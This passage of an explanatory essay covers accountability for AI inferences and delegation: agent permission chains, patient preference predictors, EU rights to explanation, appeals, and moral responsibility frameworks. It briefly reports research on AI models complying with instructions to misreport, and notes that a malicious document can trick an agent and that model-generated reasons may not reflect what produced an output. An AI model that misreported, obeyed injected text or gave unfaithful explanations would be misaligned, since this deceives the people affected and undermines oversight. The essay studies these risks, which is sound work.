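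Asking the user could also make her more honest, since she would have to approve the false claim explicitly. The experiments did not test this, but the difference between writing rules and setting a dial suggests it might. Of the guardrails Köbis and colleagues tested, the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting added to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity were much less effective for three of the four models.

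### Passing authority along a chain

An assistant may hand part of its work to other agents, such as one that searches for tickets and another that pays for them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, sets out how authority should pass between agents. Under it, delegating a task also means transferring authority and responsibility, with clear limits on both.

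How much freedom an agent should have depends on the task, including its *reversibility* (whether the action can be undone) and *verifiability* (how easily someone can check the result). An assistant can safely draft an email alone, but sending it is hard to undo. A programmer can test code automatically, while an expert needs time to assess open-ended research. If nobody can check a task, Tomašev and colleagues would divide it into parts that someone can check. Dividing it helps less with matters of taste, where only the user can judge the result. For such tasks, they would involve a person to specify what she values.

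They would allow standing permissions for routine, reversible, low-stakes tasks. For high-stakes tasks, an agent should receive permission only when it needs it and only for as long as the task lasts, with a human's approval if necessary. An agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part requires. For example, an agent that searches for tickets doesn't need the user's card number.

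A person can also supervise only so many agents without tiring or missing errors, a limit that management researchers call the *span of control*. If 50 agents each asked their supervisor ten questions a day and each answer took two minutes, answering them all would take almost 17 hours. Bara (2026) proposes *HAIF*, a still untested workplace framework in which a named person is responsible for every AI output. Bara also points out that organisations find such oversight harder to justify as AI gets better, even though the consequences of going without it grow.

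Small misunderstandings can also accumulate in long chains of agents. Tomašev and colleagues use the term *zone of indifference* for the range of instructions that an agent carries out without question. If the zone is wide, every agent in the chain may pass on a slightly wrong request.

This can happen even when every agent follows the cost rule. Suppose three agents in a row each have to interpret what the user wants. Each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. With *c* = 1 and *L* = 10, each agent calculates an expected loss of 0.5 from its own errors, which is less than *c*, so it doesn't ask. But all three are right only 86% of the time, so the expected loss for the whole chain is about 1.4, which is more than *c*, and one of them should have asked the user.

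Tomašev and colleagues propose placing *liability firebreaks* in such chains, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. Before handing the payment to an unfamiliar agent, for instance, a booking agent would have to guarantee the traveller against any loss or ask her to approve the transfer. An AI agent has no money of its own, so a company or an insurer would have to back the guarantee.

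Firebreaks would make it clear who has to ask for permission, which the cost rule alone does not. But accepting liability does not replace permission. If a company promises to refund a wrong ticket, it reduces the traveller's loss, but she still hasn't agreed to the purchase. Nobody has tried the framework at scale, and much of it assumes markets in which agents bid for tasks and build reputations.

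*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a paper by researchers at Huawei, takes a stricter approach based on explicit permissions. An agent can open a file only if an unbroken chain of delegation connects it to a person who has access to the file, and only if the agent is working in an active session that covers the file. The software checks both conditions whenever the agent tries to act.

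In one example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent can then read a folder if Bob can read it and the agent's session covers it. The agent loses access when the hour ends or someone removes the session.

People can limit a delegation by subject, circumstances or time, or require several people to approve it. They can also limit how many times the agent's authority can be passed on (*K*). If *K* = 0, the agent can't pass it on. With *K* = 1, the traveller's assistant could use a booking agent, but that agent couldn't pass the authority on to anyone else.

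These checks don't use predictions. An agent that is certain Bob would let it read a folder still can't open it without a delegation from him. This is the scheme's main advantage over the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, which relies on agents to recognise when a request is ambiguous enough to question. Explicit limits also hold if a malicious document tricks the agent, though the agent can then misuse the access it has.

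But the scheme provides no way to judge whether an authorised action is a good one. An assistant with permission to spend €150 on tickets could buy the 6 a.m. departure without breaking any limit. Ibrahim and Li also allow full delegation without conditions, and a user who tires of setting limits may choose it for everything. The two approaches work best together, with explicit permissions setting the outer limits and the cost rule determining when the assistant asks the user before acting within them.

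### When the person cannot answer

An assistant cannot always ask people what they want. Some patients are unconscious or have lost the capacity to decide about their treatment, so someone else has to decide for them. In many countries, relatives or other *surrogates* try to make the choice the patient would have made, a standard called *substituted judgment*. The main alternative is to choose whatever best promotes the patient's welfare, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* explains.

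*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports that when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, surrogates identify the patient's preference only slightly more often than they would by chance. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very distressing. An *advance directive*, in which people record their wishes while they can, would help, but most people never write one, and those who do may not foresee the situation that arises.

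Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor* in 2014, though the idea dates back to 2007, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a particular patient would want. Rid and Wendler intended the predictor to help surrogates and doctors decide.

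Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in 2024. It would be a large language model trained further on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records, past treatment decisions and questionnaires. Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want artificial nutrition to continue. A model based on surveys might predict that she would not, because most young women like her would not, but a personalised model might use evidence in her own writing that she would.

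### How accurate these predictions are

The first test of a machine-learning predictor of patients' preferences used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) compared three models that predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic data, one used information likely to be in medical records, and one used richer information about the person's preferences. The models were up to 70.6% accurate, and all three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did.

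The best model predicted participants' wishes better than their partners did, which is a meaningful result, but it was still wrong about roughly three people in ten. How much that accuracy means also depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 60% did, a model that predicted "yes" for everyone would be right 60% of the time. Resuscitation is also a yes-or-no question, simpler than many choices families face.

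*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a more encouraging result from outside medicine. Researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used the transcripts to simulate them with a language model. The simulations matched people's answers to a general social survey about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The raw accuracy is lower, because people don't always repeat their own answers. If they repeated 80% of them, for example, the simulations would match 68%.

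Nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction of her wishes is right. She may die, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Researchers instead ask healthy people about imagined situations and test whether a model or a relative can predict their answers. Earp and colleagues acknowledge this limit but point out that it applies equally to surrogates. That is a fair reply to anyone who would reject the predictor and keep relying on relatives' guesses, but it doesn't help a doctor judge how far to trust a prediction about such a patient.

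### Whether an accurate prediction respects the patient

Critics such as Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin object to the survey-based predictor even if it is accurate, arguing that respecting a patient's autonomy requires more than getting her preference right. On a strong version of this view, a decision made for her should rest only on reasons and evidence she would have considered herself. If she would never have refused treatment on the grounds that other women her age did, their survey answers are the wrong basis for deciding for her. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* repeats this concern about relying on traits such as race, age or socioeconomic status.

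Earp and colleagues designed the personalised predictor partly to answer this objection, since it would draw on the patient's own words and choices. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, replied that a language model still wouldn't understand the patient's reasons and might default to the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues answered that it is useful to know whether a grandfather would want treatment even if nobody knows why. They added that a predictor could point to evidence, such as an email from 1990 in which he wrote that he would never want to live in a certain condition.

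The email is a better answer than the prediction because the family can read it, decide how seriously he meant it and recall what he said afterwards. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its output, so the predictor is useful mainly for finding evidence that people can judge for themselves.

The personalised predictor doesn't fully meet the autonomy objection, because a patient may not have agreed to this use of her personal data. Jakob Mainz has also argued that people can have preferences about how a decision is made, as well as about the treatment. S might have wanted her husband to decide, even if he was more likely than a computer to get it wrong. Earp and colleagues would ideally obtain a patient's consent in advance and otherwise ask her surrogate. They also suggest that the model could predict her preferences about the process, but that would mean predicting whether she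 would have permitted the prediction.

There is also disagreement about what to predict. Earp and colleagues agree with Ben Schwan that the predictor should identify the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen a different one. If she had always refused injections because she feared needles, they would not treat this as a reason to withhold an intravenous drug. This seems humane, but it makes the predictor harder to test, because researchers can't simply compare its predictions with patients' real choices. They must also judge which of those choices to disregard.

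Earp and colleagues want families to be free to ignore the predictor, and surrogates and doctors to remain responsible for the decision. Critics reply that relatives may find it hard to argue against a number that seems to represent the patient's wishes. In practice, the prediction could become the default unless the family can show that it is wrong.

Whether using a predictor is justified depends on what would happen without it. A patient with no relatives and no advance directive might get a decision that ignores her values entirely, so even an imperfect prediction based on her own writing could be an improvement. The case for using a predictor is weaker when a close relative knows her well, and weaker still when she has left clear instructions.

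Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest using the predictor earlier, to draft an advance directive while the person can still read and correct it. A woman's draft might state that she would refuse artificial nutrition if she had no prospect of recovery. She could approve, change or delete that sentence, and name her husband to decide anything the directive doesn't cover. Her doctors would then have her own instructions instead of a prediction.

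## How the profiled person can see, correct and contest the inference

Profiled people can often tell better than a reviewer whether an inference about them is right. A woman who reads a draft directive about her own medical wishes can usually tell whether it is correct. The applicant whom the lender refused at 12% may know that the missed payment on her credit file belongs to someone with the same name, and the traveller to Lyon knows who is paying for her ticket.

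Profiled people have a personal interest in the decision, so someone still has to check what they say. A 15-year-old has a reason to tell ChatGPT that she is 19, and a claimant who has committed fraud will probably deny it. But a profiled person may also have evidence that nobody else has.

To use evidence against an inference, the profiled person has to find out that a company profiled her, see what it inferred, and understand how the inference affected the decision. The company then has to correct the inference, reconsider the decision, and fix any other decisions that relied on the same mistake.

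### Finding out about the profile

An applicant refused by a lender may not know that a score was the reason. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reports in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them and their rights. The committee heard, for example, about systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

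The GDPR requires companies to tell people about solely automated decisions. Levitina (2024) points out in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that a company can add a human reviewer, conclude that the duty no longer applies and tell people nothing. Someone who doesn't know that software was involved has no reason to ask whether the review was real. Levitina would require companies to disclose the automation in every case, and how much the humans contributed.

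Deployers of the high-risk systems listed in the EU's AI Act will have to inform people when such a system is used to make, or help make, a decision about them. This duty starts on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Notice is less consistent when an AI company profiles its own users. OpenAI emails users when a new age prediction moves them out of the adult version of ChatGPT. But if an assistant leaves figures out of an answer because it has recorded that the user is anxious, she gets no message, and the answer looks complete.

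### What ChatGPT users thought of inferences about themselves

According to Levitina, the GDPR's right of access can cover inferred data as well as data the person supplied. Monteiro and colleagues studied how people react when they see inferences about themselves. Their tool took up to 100 of each participant's recent ChatGPT conversations and used up to four of the participant's messages from each to make inferences about their identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. Participants could use a graph to trace any inference back to the extracted facts and the messages those facts came from.

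Each of the 18 participants rated 12 inferences, two per category. In each category, the participant chose one inference and the tool added the one it ranked as most sensitive among the rest. One inference was missing, which left 215.

Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they reported more curiosity than distress, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Intrusive inferences had an average comfort of 1.7 when they were surprising, compared with 3.2 when they were not. One participant, on reading that she might be socially isolated, did not dispute it but was disturbed that the system could work it out from her earlier chats.

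Another 22 inferences made participants uncomfortable because they were wrong. The tool attributed a detail from a pasted job advertisement to the participant who was applying for the job. It treated one woman's single request as a habit. When another participant brainstormed for a course called "acting for business", it inferred an interest in acting. A reviewer with the same transcript might have agreed with the tool, because only the participant knew why the text was there.

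Correction would not help with the 15 inferences that were accurate but uncomfortable, such as one that connected legal records with a participant's gender identity. For these, people wanted *restriction*, where the system keeps the inference but limits who can use it. Some also wanted inferences from a single task to expire when it ended.

Acceptance depended heavily on who would use the inference:

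| User and purpose | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 |
| Outside tools, to act on the person's behalf | 2.34 |

Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the platform but not with the others. Even the nine participants most concerned about privacy rated the platform 3.56 on average. However, each question paired a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings can't show which mattered more. About half of the participants couldn't distinguish outside tools from advertising because the idea was too abstract, so the lowest figure is weak evidence of how people will feel about AI agents.

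The sample was also small and unusual. All 18 participants lived in the United States, most were young, 15 used language models every day, and all had agreed to let researchers' software process their chats. The tool approximates what a company could infer, and commercial assistants may form different profiles. No participant lost a loan or an account because of an inference. The study is therefore better evidence of the kinds of objections people have than of how common each one is.

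### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked for the reasoning, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

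The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this amounts to "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Otherwise the person could not properly use their right to contest the decision.

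The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant how far different data would have changed the result. In the running example, the lender might explain that with €300 more in monthly income, her estimated risk would have been 9%. She could then notice that the lender had used her old salary. Sending her a mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because she could not be expected to follow either one.

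An explanation like this covers only the facts the lender chose to vary. If it mentions income but the real problem is a stranger's missed payment wrongly recorded as hers, the applicant won't discover the mistake. She also needs the data itself, which the Court treated as a separate part of the right of access. CK could demand both the credit profile the agency had created about her and an explanation of it.

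An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers. CK could then have checked the explanation herself. The Court did not require this, so a person may get an explanation that she understands but can't verify. That is a serious weakness, given what CK was told, and it is worse for language models because the reasons they generate can be unreliable. A false explanation breaks the law, but often only a regulator or a court will discover that it is false.

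The agency had also argued that trade secrets allowed it to withhold more detail. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the information includes other people's personal data. The Court also held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret.

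This seems a fair compromise, because competitors don't get the formula and the company doesn't judge its own claim to secrecy. But it can be slow. In October 2019, more than five years before the ruling, an Austrian court had found that the agency had broken the law. Later cases may go faster. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

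### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right in Dun & Bradstreet applies only to solely automated decisions, so a lender can decline to give that explanation if a loan officer actually considered the file. Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, even if a human had the final say. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

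Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer groups, takes this to mean that the article does not apply where the GDPR already provides an explanation. It will therefore mainly be used for decisions that a human made with AI advice. The deployer must give the explanation, so a lender would have to explain what part a credit score played in its decision, but it may not know how the credit agency calculated the score.

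Under the amended Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk now don't apply until 2 December 2027. The right in Article 86 depends on that classification, so people probably can't rely on it before then.

Some people will have to wait longer. If a high-risk system was already in use on that date, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender that keeps its old model might not owe anyone an Article 86 explanation for years, which gives it a reason not to replace the model.

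BEUC wants guidelines that encourage deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain. A person who suspects a breach after reading the explanation could complain to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in her country. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, several member states had not yet appointed all the authorities they need when the amendment was adopted in summer 2026.

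### Why a wrong inference is hard to correct

Under the GDPR, people can require a company to correct inaccurate personal data. This works well for a payment that a bank recorded in the wrong file, but badly for a forecast, because nobody can show today that a prediction about next year is false. Even if a loan applicant later repaid in full, that would not prove that an estimated 12% risk of default was wrong. She can challenge the facts behind the estimate, such as her salary. She could also object to the group of borrowers with whom the lender compared her, but there is no agreed rule for choosing that group.

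An inference such as "unreliable" is closer to an opinion than a fact, and how far the right to correction covers opinions is uncertain. In a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments were personal data. Its examples of inaccuracy were narrow, such as mixed-up scripts or comments that failed to record what the examiner thought. A lender could argue by analogy that an applicant's 12% score is accurate because the model produced it. The applicant could reply that, as the Court also said, accuracy depends on what the data is for, and that the lender uses the score to judge her rather than to record the model's output. She may do better to add missing facts to her file, which the GDPR also allows.

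Deleting the source of an inference may leave the inference in place. Shaikh and colleagues' system merged two notes about ice cream recipes into the claim that the user was regularly distracted. If the user deleted one of the notes, the claim could remain, and an assistant with access to her old chats could infer it again. Monteiro and colleagues therefore recommend letting users accept or reject each inference before the assistant uses it. But for a rejection to last, the assistant has to keep a record of the claim the user wanted to remove.

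A profiled person may also have to give up more privacy to prove a mistake, as adults do when they verify their age for ChatGPT. A freelancer whose income a lender has underestimated might send bank statements that also reveal her medical bills and political donations. A user whom an assistant has wrongly labelled as anxious could hardly disprove it without saying more about her mental health. Companies can limit this loss of privacy by asking only for evidence of the disputed fact, or by accepting the user's word when little depends on it, such as when she tells an assistant that she dislikes early flights.

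### Repairing later decisions

Suppose a credit agency corrects the applicant's file after three lenders have refused her. The GDPR generally requires the agency to tell those lenders about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It does not expressly require them to reopen their refusals, so she may have to apply again.

An assistant can repeat a mistake much faster. By the time the traveller tells it that her employer is paying, it may have booked two more cheap flights and told a hotel-booking agent that she wants the cheapest room. Correcting the profile does not undo the bookings or retract the message. Tracing an inference back to its source helps a person find the error, but to repair the consequences, a company also needs a record of every decision that used the inference and every recipient of it. It could then rerun those decisions and tell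 the person which ones would have been different.

### Whether an appeal can replace earlier review

An appeal gives the reviewer information that the system did not have and the first reviewer often lacked, but it helps only people who appeal. Levitina argues that a human must hear the appeal, since it would not make sense for one automated decision to be the final ruling on another.

None of the cases described so far comes with figures on how many people appealed and how many won. The share of wrong decisions that appeals correct is:

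*k* × *m* × *w*

Appeals correct a share *k* × *m* × *w* of wrong decisions, where *k* is the share of wrongly treated people who learn enough to appeal, *m* is the share of those who do appeal, and *w* is the share of their appeals that succeed. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 60% learn enough to appeal, 10% of those appeal, and half of them win. Appeals then correct 30 refusals, or 3%. A reviewer who caught 30% of the wrong refusals beforehand would correct 300, though she might also overturn some decisions that were right. For appeals to correct as many, all 600 people who knew enough to appeal would have to do so.

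The success rate of appeals is, on its own, a poor measure of how well they work. If only 6% of wrongly refused applicants appeal, a lender could truthfully report that half of their appeals succeed while 97% of its wrong refusals stand. A high rate may mean that the original decisions are bad or that only people with very strong cases appeal, and a low rate may mean that the decisions are good or that reviewers defer to the AI system's score.

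How much an appeal can achieve also depends on the kind of decision:

| Decision | Does the person find out? | Can she show the mistake? | What can a successful appeal restore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT treats an adult as a minor | Usually | Yes, with an identity document | Nearly everything |
| A lender refuses a loan | Yes, but perhaps not why | Sometimes, if a recorded fact is wrong | The loan, perhaps too late |
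| A platform suspends a driver | Yes | Sometimes, with trip records | The account, but not necessarily the lost earnings |
| A company reports a harmless user to the police | Perhaps only when the police arrive | Rarely | Very little |
| An assistant buys a non-refundable ticket | Yes | Yes | The money, if someone agrees to refund it |

An appeal can reasonably replace earlier review for the age check, as long as it is quick and the person can choose how to prove her age. In the driver's case it is a poor substitute, because he may be unable to pay his rent while he waits. It is almost useless after a report to the police.

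Companies and agencies could often involve the profiled person before acting on an inference. A lender could send an applicant the main facts behind a likely refusal and give her two days to correct them. A benefits agency could ask a claimant to explain a suspicious payment before it stops her money. A warning can give a fraudster time to escape, which is a good reason to freeze a large transfer immediately. It is a weaker reason to stop a monthly benefit without warning, because the agency risks only one more payment.

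Some people still won't reply, because they are ill, don't understand the letter or don't trust the agency, and they may be the ones whom a wrong decision harms most. An agency that relies on people to object should therefore have staff investigate a random sample of uncontested decisions. This would help the people in the sample and let the agency estimate how many mistakes its appeals process misses.

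## Who is morally responsible when the decision is shared

An appeal can get a claimant his money back without settling who was to blame for stopping it. For example, a self-employed decorator receives a housing benefit, and his income varies from month to month because his clients often pay late. The welfare agency has bought a fraud detection tool, and most of the self-employed people it flags have done nothing wrong. The tool flags the decorator, an officer approves the flag, and the agency stops his benefit, although he had reported every payment correctly.

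Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding someone morally responsible for an outcome. The person must have had some *control* over it, meaning at least that their actions contributed to it, and enough *knowledge* of what they were doing. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, apply both conditions to people who oversee AI. The knowledge condition also covers what a person should have known, since ignorance is a poor excuse if they could easily have found out.

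| Party | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chose the training data and what the model predicts, but did not handle this claim | Could have tested the tool on self-employed claimants |
| Deployer (the agency) | Chose the tool, the threshold and the officers' workload | Could have asked for error rates, and hears the appeals |
| Reviewer (the officer) | Could have rejected the flag | Has the decorator's file, but not the tool's error rates |
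| AI system | Produced the flag | Has no understanding of what losing a benefit means |
| Profiled person (the decorator) | Could have explained his income if someone had asked | Knows his income, but not that the tool flagged him |

On these facts, the agency seems most to blame because it had the most control and could most easily have learned about the fault. Small changes to the facts would shift the blame. If the file had contained his invoices and the officer had had time to read them, much of the blame would be hers. If the developer had found the fault in testing and kept quiet, the agency would have a fairly good excuse.

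The tool contributed to the outcome as directly as anyone did. But Faas and colleagues point out that the dominant philosophical accounts limit moral agency to beings with the capacities of a typical adult human, which excludes small children, animals and computers.

Some people in the chain may have the knowledge but not the control. If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' disputed account is right, OpenAI's investigators were in this position, and the people who overruled them had both, because the investigators had told them.

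### Whether anyone is left to blame

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that there may be nobody who meets the conditions for being responsible for what a learning machine does. Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for its actions. But the manufacturer of a learning machine does not specify its behaviour in advance, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict it, even in principle. If people are responsible only for what they can predict and control, neither is responsible. Matthias thought it unrealistic to stop using such machines, and concluded that society faces a *responsibility gap* that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

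The decorator's case fits this argument badly. The developer may not have written a rule against self-employed people, and the model may have learned from past cases that irregular income often went with fraud. Even so, the developer could have predicted that the tool would make mistakes, and a test on a few hundred self-employed claimants would have revealed this one, although nobody could have predicted that it would flag this man in this month. Similarly, the owner of an aggressive dog is to blame for letting it off the lead, even without being able to predict whom it will bite. A gap is more plausible when no reasonable test would have exposed the error.

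In a 2021 article, Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap and rejects the premise that responsibility is a single thing that either applies or doesn't. People hold one another responsible in several ways, for instance by demanding reasons, criticising someone's character or imposing a penalty. Even if nobody deserved punishment for the decorator's lost benefit, the agency could still owe him an explanation.

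This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a gap in blame leaves nothing to be done, but it may not answer Matthias. Other philosophers have since separated a gap in *culpability*, where nobody deserves blame, from gaps in explaining a decision, in answering to the public and in preventing future harm. Matthias was mainly concerned with culpability, and explaining a decision doesn't make anyone culpable for it.

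Peter Königs, writing in 2022, questions a different premise, that a responsibility gap would be a serious problem. He asks those who believe in gaps to state more precisely when they occur and to explain why anyone should worry about them. Explaining why a gap matters is hard when the error is a freak one, because the agency can repay the decorator without anybody deserving blame, much as an insurer pays for storm damage. It is easier when an agency chooses a tool that nobody understands. If buying an opaque tool were enough to escape blame, agencies would have a reason to buy opaque tools. I think most people would agree on reflection that the agency can still be blamed, because it chose to buy the tool knowing that it could not predict the results.

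### Many small faults

Suppose the developer skipped a two-day test, the agency's buyer accepted the overall accuracy figure in the brochure, a manager doubled the number of claims officers had to clear each day, and the officer stopped opening attachments. Any one of them could have prevented the error, though none did anything very bad.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 that so many officials contribute to government decisions that it is hard to identify anyone as responsible for them. He called this the *problem of many hands*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that technology adds to the problem because people and machines now share tasks and affect one another's work, which makes it harder to reconstruct what happened.

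Thompson wanted to judge each official by what they contributed and by whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that punishes people for things they may have had no part in, and blaming the whole organisation, because that lets every individual off. Judging each person separately takes a lot of work, but it suits the decorator's case. It also avoids treating blame as a fixed quantity, with smaller shares when more people are involved. If each of four people would have prevented the error by doing their job, each is to blame for not doing it.

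### The human nearest the harm

In practice, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming this person protects the reputation of a technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", who had only limited control over it.

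One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators thought that too much water was flowing through the cooling system and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. No indicator showed that someone had left important valves closed after a test two days earlier. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

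Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects that attention stopped with them and missed the people who had designed the control room, run the plant and regulated it. The welfare officer is in a similar position. Her screen shows a flag but no error rate, and her name is on the letter to the decorator.

The crumple zone idea is easy to overuse, because the reviewer nearest to a decision can also be at fault for it. For example, an officer who had the invoices in front of her and plenty of time to review them is not a crumple zone. Showing that the wrong person was blamed requires first working out who deserved the blame.

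### Control by tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way of designing systems so that people remain responsible for them. In a 2018 article, they defined *meaningful human control* by two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands their own moral responsibility for its effects.

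Neither condition requires a human to check every decision, so an automated system could meet both. Having a reviewer at the end of a system does not guarantee that it meets either. The welfare officer does not understand the tool well enough to meet the tracing condition. The agency could fix this by training someone to know the tool's weaknesses and giving them the authority to suspend it.

Tracking is harder when a system acts on an inferred profile. The agency's reason for stopping a benefit is that the claimant deceived it, but the tool responds to irregular income. The two may go together for many claimants. But if the decorator had lied about his income and the recorded payments had been the same, the tool's output would also have been the same, so the tool does not track deception.

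Human investigators also infer deception from signs, but they can meet that standard because they can drop a suspicion when they learn that the clients paid late. The tool can do so only if someone enters that fact and the model can use it. On a reasonable reading, the whole process must respond to the person's actual situation, even if the model alone doesn't. An officer who phones the decorator before stopping his benefit could supply the missing fact, as an identity document does for OpenAI's age check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition does not specify how reliably a system must respond, so applying it takes a lot of judgement.

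With an assistant, the reasons that matter most are usually the user's own. The traveller to Lyon wanted cheap tickets to save her own money, but her assistant guessed that she puts price before comfort. As long as she paid for her own tickets, the guess led to the same bookings as her real reason, and the assistant's record looked excellent. Once her employer paid, her reason no longer applied, but the assistant still acted on its guess.

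A high rate of correct predictions is therefore weak evidence of tracking, which requires the assistant to behave differently when her reasons change. It could store the reason along with the preference ("chooses cheap fares when paying for herself"), if she has given one, and ask her when the circumstances differ. Without the reason, it can't reliably tell which changes matter.

### Measuring a reviewer's causal share

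Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, tried to put a number on how much a human contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. For a reviewer who makes the final decision, the measure is:

Resp = H(*X* | *Y*) / H(*X*), where H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

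*X* is the reviewer's decision and *Y* is the system's output. The *entropy* H(*X*) is the uncertainty about her decision, measured in bits. H(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the system's output. Her share is 0 if she always copies the system, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if her decisions have no connection with the output.

Suppose a tool flags half of 1,000 claims, and the officer departs from it in 10% of the flagged claims and 10% of the others. She stops half of the benefits overall, so the uncertainty about her decision, H(*X*), is 1 bit. Someone who knows the tool's output can predict her decision correctly 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so her causal share is 47%. If she departs from the tool in only 1% of cases, her share is 8%.

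Douer and Meyer distinguish a person's *role responsibility*, the duties she formally has, from her *causal responsibility*, what she actually contributes. An officer can have full authority over every claim and still have little effect on the decisions. They calculated that a perfectly rational person's share of causal responsibility falls below 20% when the system is more than twice as good as she is at telling two kinds of case apart, provided that both weigh the possible errors in the same way. In their model, it made no difference whether the human had to approve each action or could only stop it, because she had the same information either way.

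*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) tested the model with sixty students, who played quality inspectors in a factory and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Each student had help from two systems, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87% correctly. The experimenters also made the rectangles harder to tell apart for half the students.

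| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The prediction failed badly in one condition, where students with low accuracy should have left almost everything to the better system but overestimated themselves and kept intervening. They would have done better by copying the system. A person's large causal share in a decision can therefore be a sign of bad judgement.

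The students also rated their own contribution from 1 to 7. Those with low accuracy gave themselves 4.3 with the weaker system and 2.5 with the better one. Across this experiment and a second one with 30 students, average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares, but this is weaker evidence than the figure suggests because it compares only six group averages. The ratings also depended more on how good students thought the system was than on what they had actually contributed.

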